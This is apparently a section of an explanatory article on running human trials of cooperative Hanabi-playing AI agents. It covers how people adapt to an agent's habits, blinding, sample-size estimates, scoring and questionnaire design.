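Seeming human is a poor goal by itself, because an agent could seem more human by making human mistakes or pausing at plausible moments, neither of which helps its partner. Predictability matters more directly, because a player has to anticipate how the partner will read a hint. But even perfect predictability isn't enough, because an agent that always discards its oldest card has it and is still nearly useless.

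### Whether people adapt to the agent

A trial can also overstate how well an agent follows human conventions, because people may learn the agent's habits. If an agent uses colour hints to mean "discard your fourth card", an attentive partner may work that out after a few games. The team's score then rises even though the agent still breaks the human convention.

In the 2021 trial, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues interpret as people adapting their play. The second set was with a different agent, so this improvement can't come only from learning one partner's habits. People may have become better at the game or at playing with programs. Improvement within a set would be more direct evidence that people adapted to a particular agent, but that trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061).

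The piKL3 trials are also consistent with adaptation. Expert testers averaged 16.93 and 19.29 with the two programs in single, anonymous games. Experts in the repeated games averaged 21.21 and 22.23 with the same programs. They also knew what they were playing with, earned money for each point, and may have been stronger players, so the two trials don't show how much of the increase came from practice.

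A builder could test whether people are learning habits specific to one agent by changing some participants' partner partway through. After eight games with one agent, half the participants would continue with it, while the others would switch, without being told, to a policy from a separate run of the same training method. If scores fell only in the second group, people had probably learned habits that worked only with the first agent. A final game with an unfamiliar person would show whether those habits had begun to interfere with ordinary human play.

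### Designing a trial

Participants should resemble the people the policy is for. The builder should set the share of each skill level before recruiting, instead of leaving it to whoever responds, and should report results by skill level as well as overall. A limit on games per person prevents a few enthusiasts from dominating the data, as they did in the Eger games.

Single games with strangers test whether people understand the policy's signals immediately, while repeated games test whether it makes a good regular partner. If the trial includes both, the single game should come first, and the analysis should keep its results separate. Each participant should play with every agent where possible, and the order should vary between participants because people improve during a session.

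Hiding the partner's identity keeps opinions about AI out of the results. A neutral username isn't enough, because a program that answers instantly or never hesitates is easy to spot. Response times can also carry information about the cards, and *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* used the timing of people's moves in one of its experiments. If a product will be labelled as AI, its builder should collect the blind ratings before revealing anything, then run a second trial with the label visible.

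To estimate how many games a trial needs, let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the scores with two agents, and d the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{d^2}$$

independent games. The standard errors in the repeated piKL3 trial imply standard deviations of about 6.2 and 5.5 points. Detecting a one-point difference would therefore take about 540 games with each agent, nearly five times as many as the experts played. With the more varied testers, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 9.5, it would take about 1,400.

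Giving both agents the same decks reduces the number of games needed, because some of the variation in scores comes from the cards. Having the same person play repeatedly increases it, because those games aren't independent. For a small team, it is often more realistic to look for a difference of three or four points, or to use something that can be measured many times in each game, such as how often people's plays fail.

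The main result should use strict scoring if participants play by the published rules. The builder should also report partial scores and the share of games that end on a third lost life, which together show whether a low average comes from occasional disasters or from weak play throughout. The builder can calculate all of these from a complete move log, and can also use it to find software faults. For example, the interface in the Eger games let players discard with all eight hint tokens available, which happened in 460 of the 2,040 games.

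After each set of games, participants can rate a short list of statements about the partner, some worded negatively to identify people who agree with everything. Once they have played with every partner, they should say which they would choose to play with again and why. Questions about skill, trust and understanding should stay separate, because a single satisfaction score would hide the kind of disagreement that SmartBot and Other-Play produced.

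The builder can also test predictability during play by pausing each game at a few points and asking participants what they expect their partner to do next, or what they think the last hint meant. Comparing the answers with what the policy does would show which signals people misread. The questions may make people think harder about their partner than they normally would, so the builder should ask them only in games that don't count towards the score.
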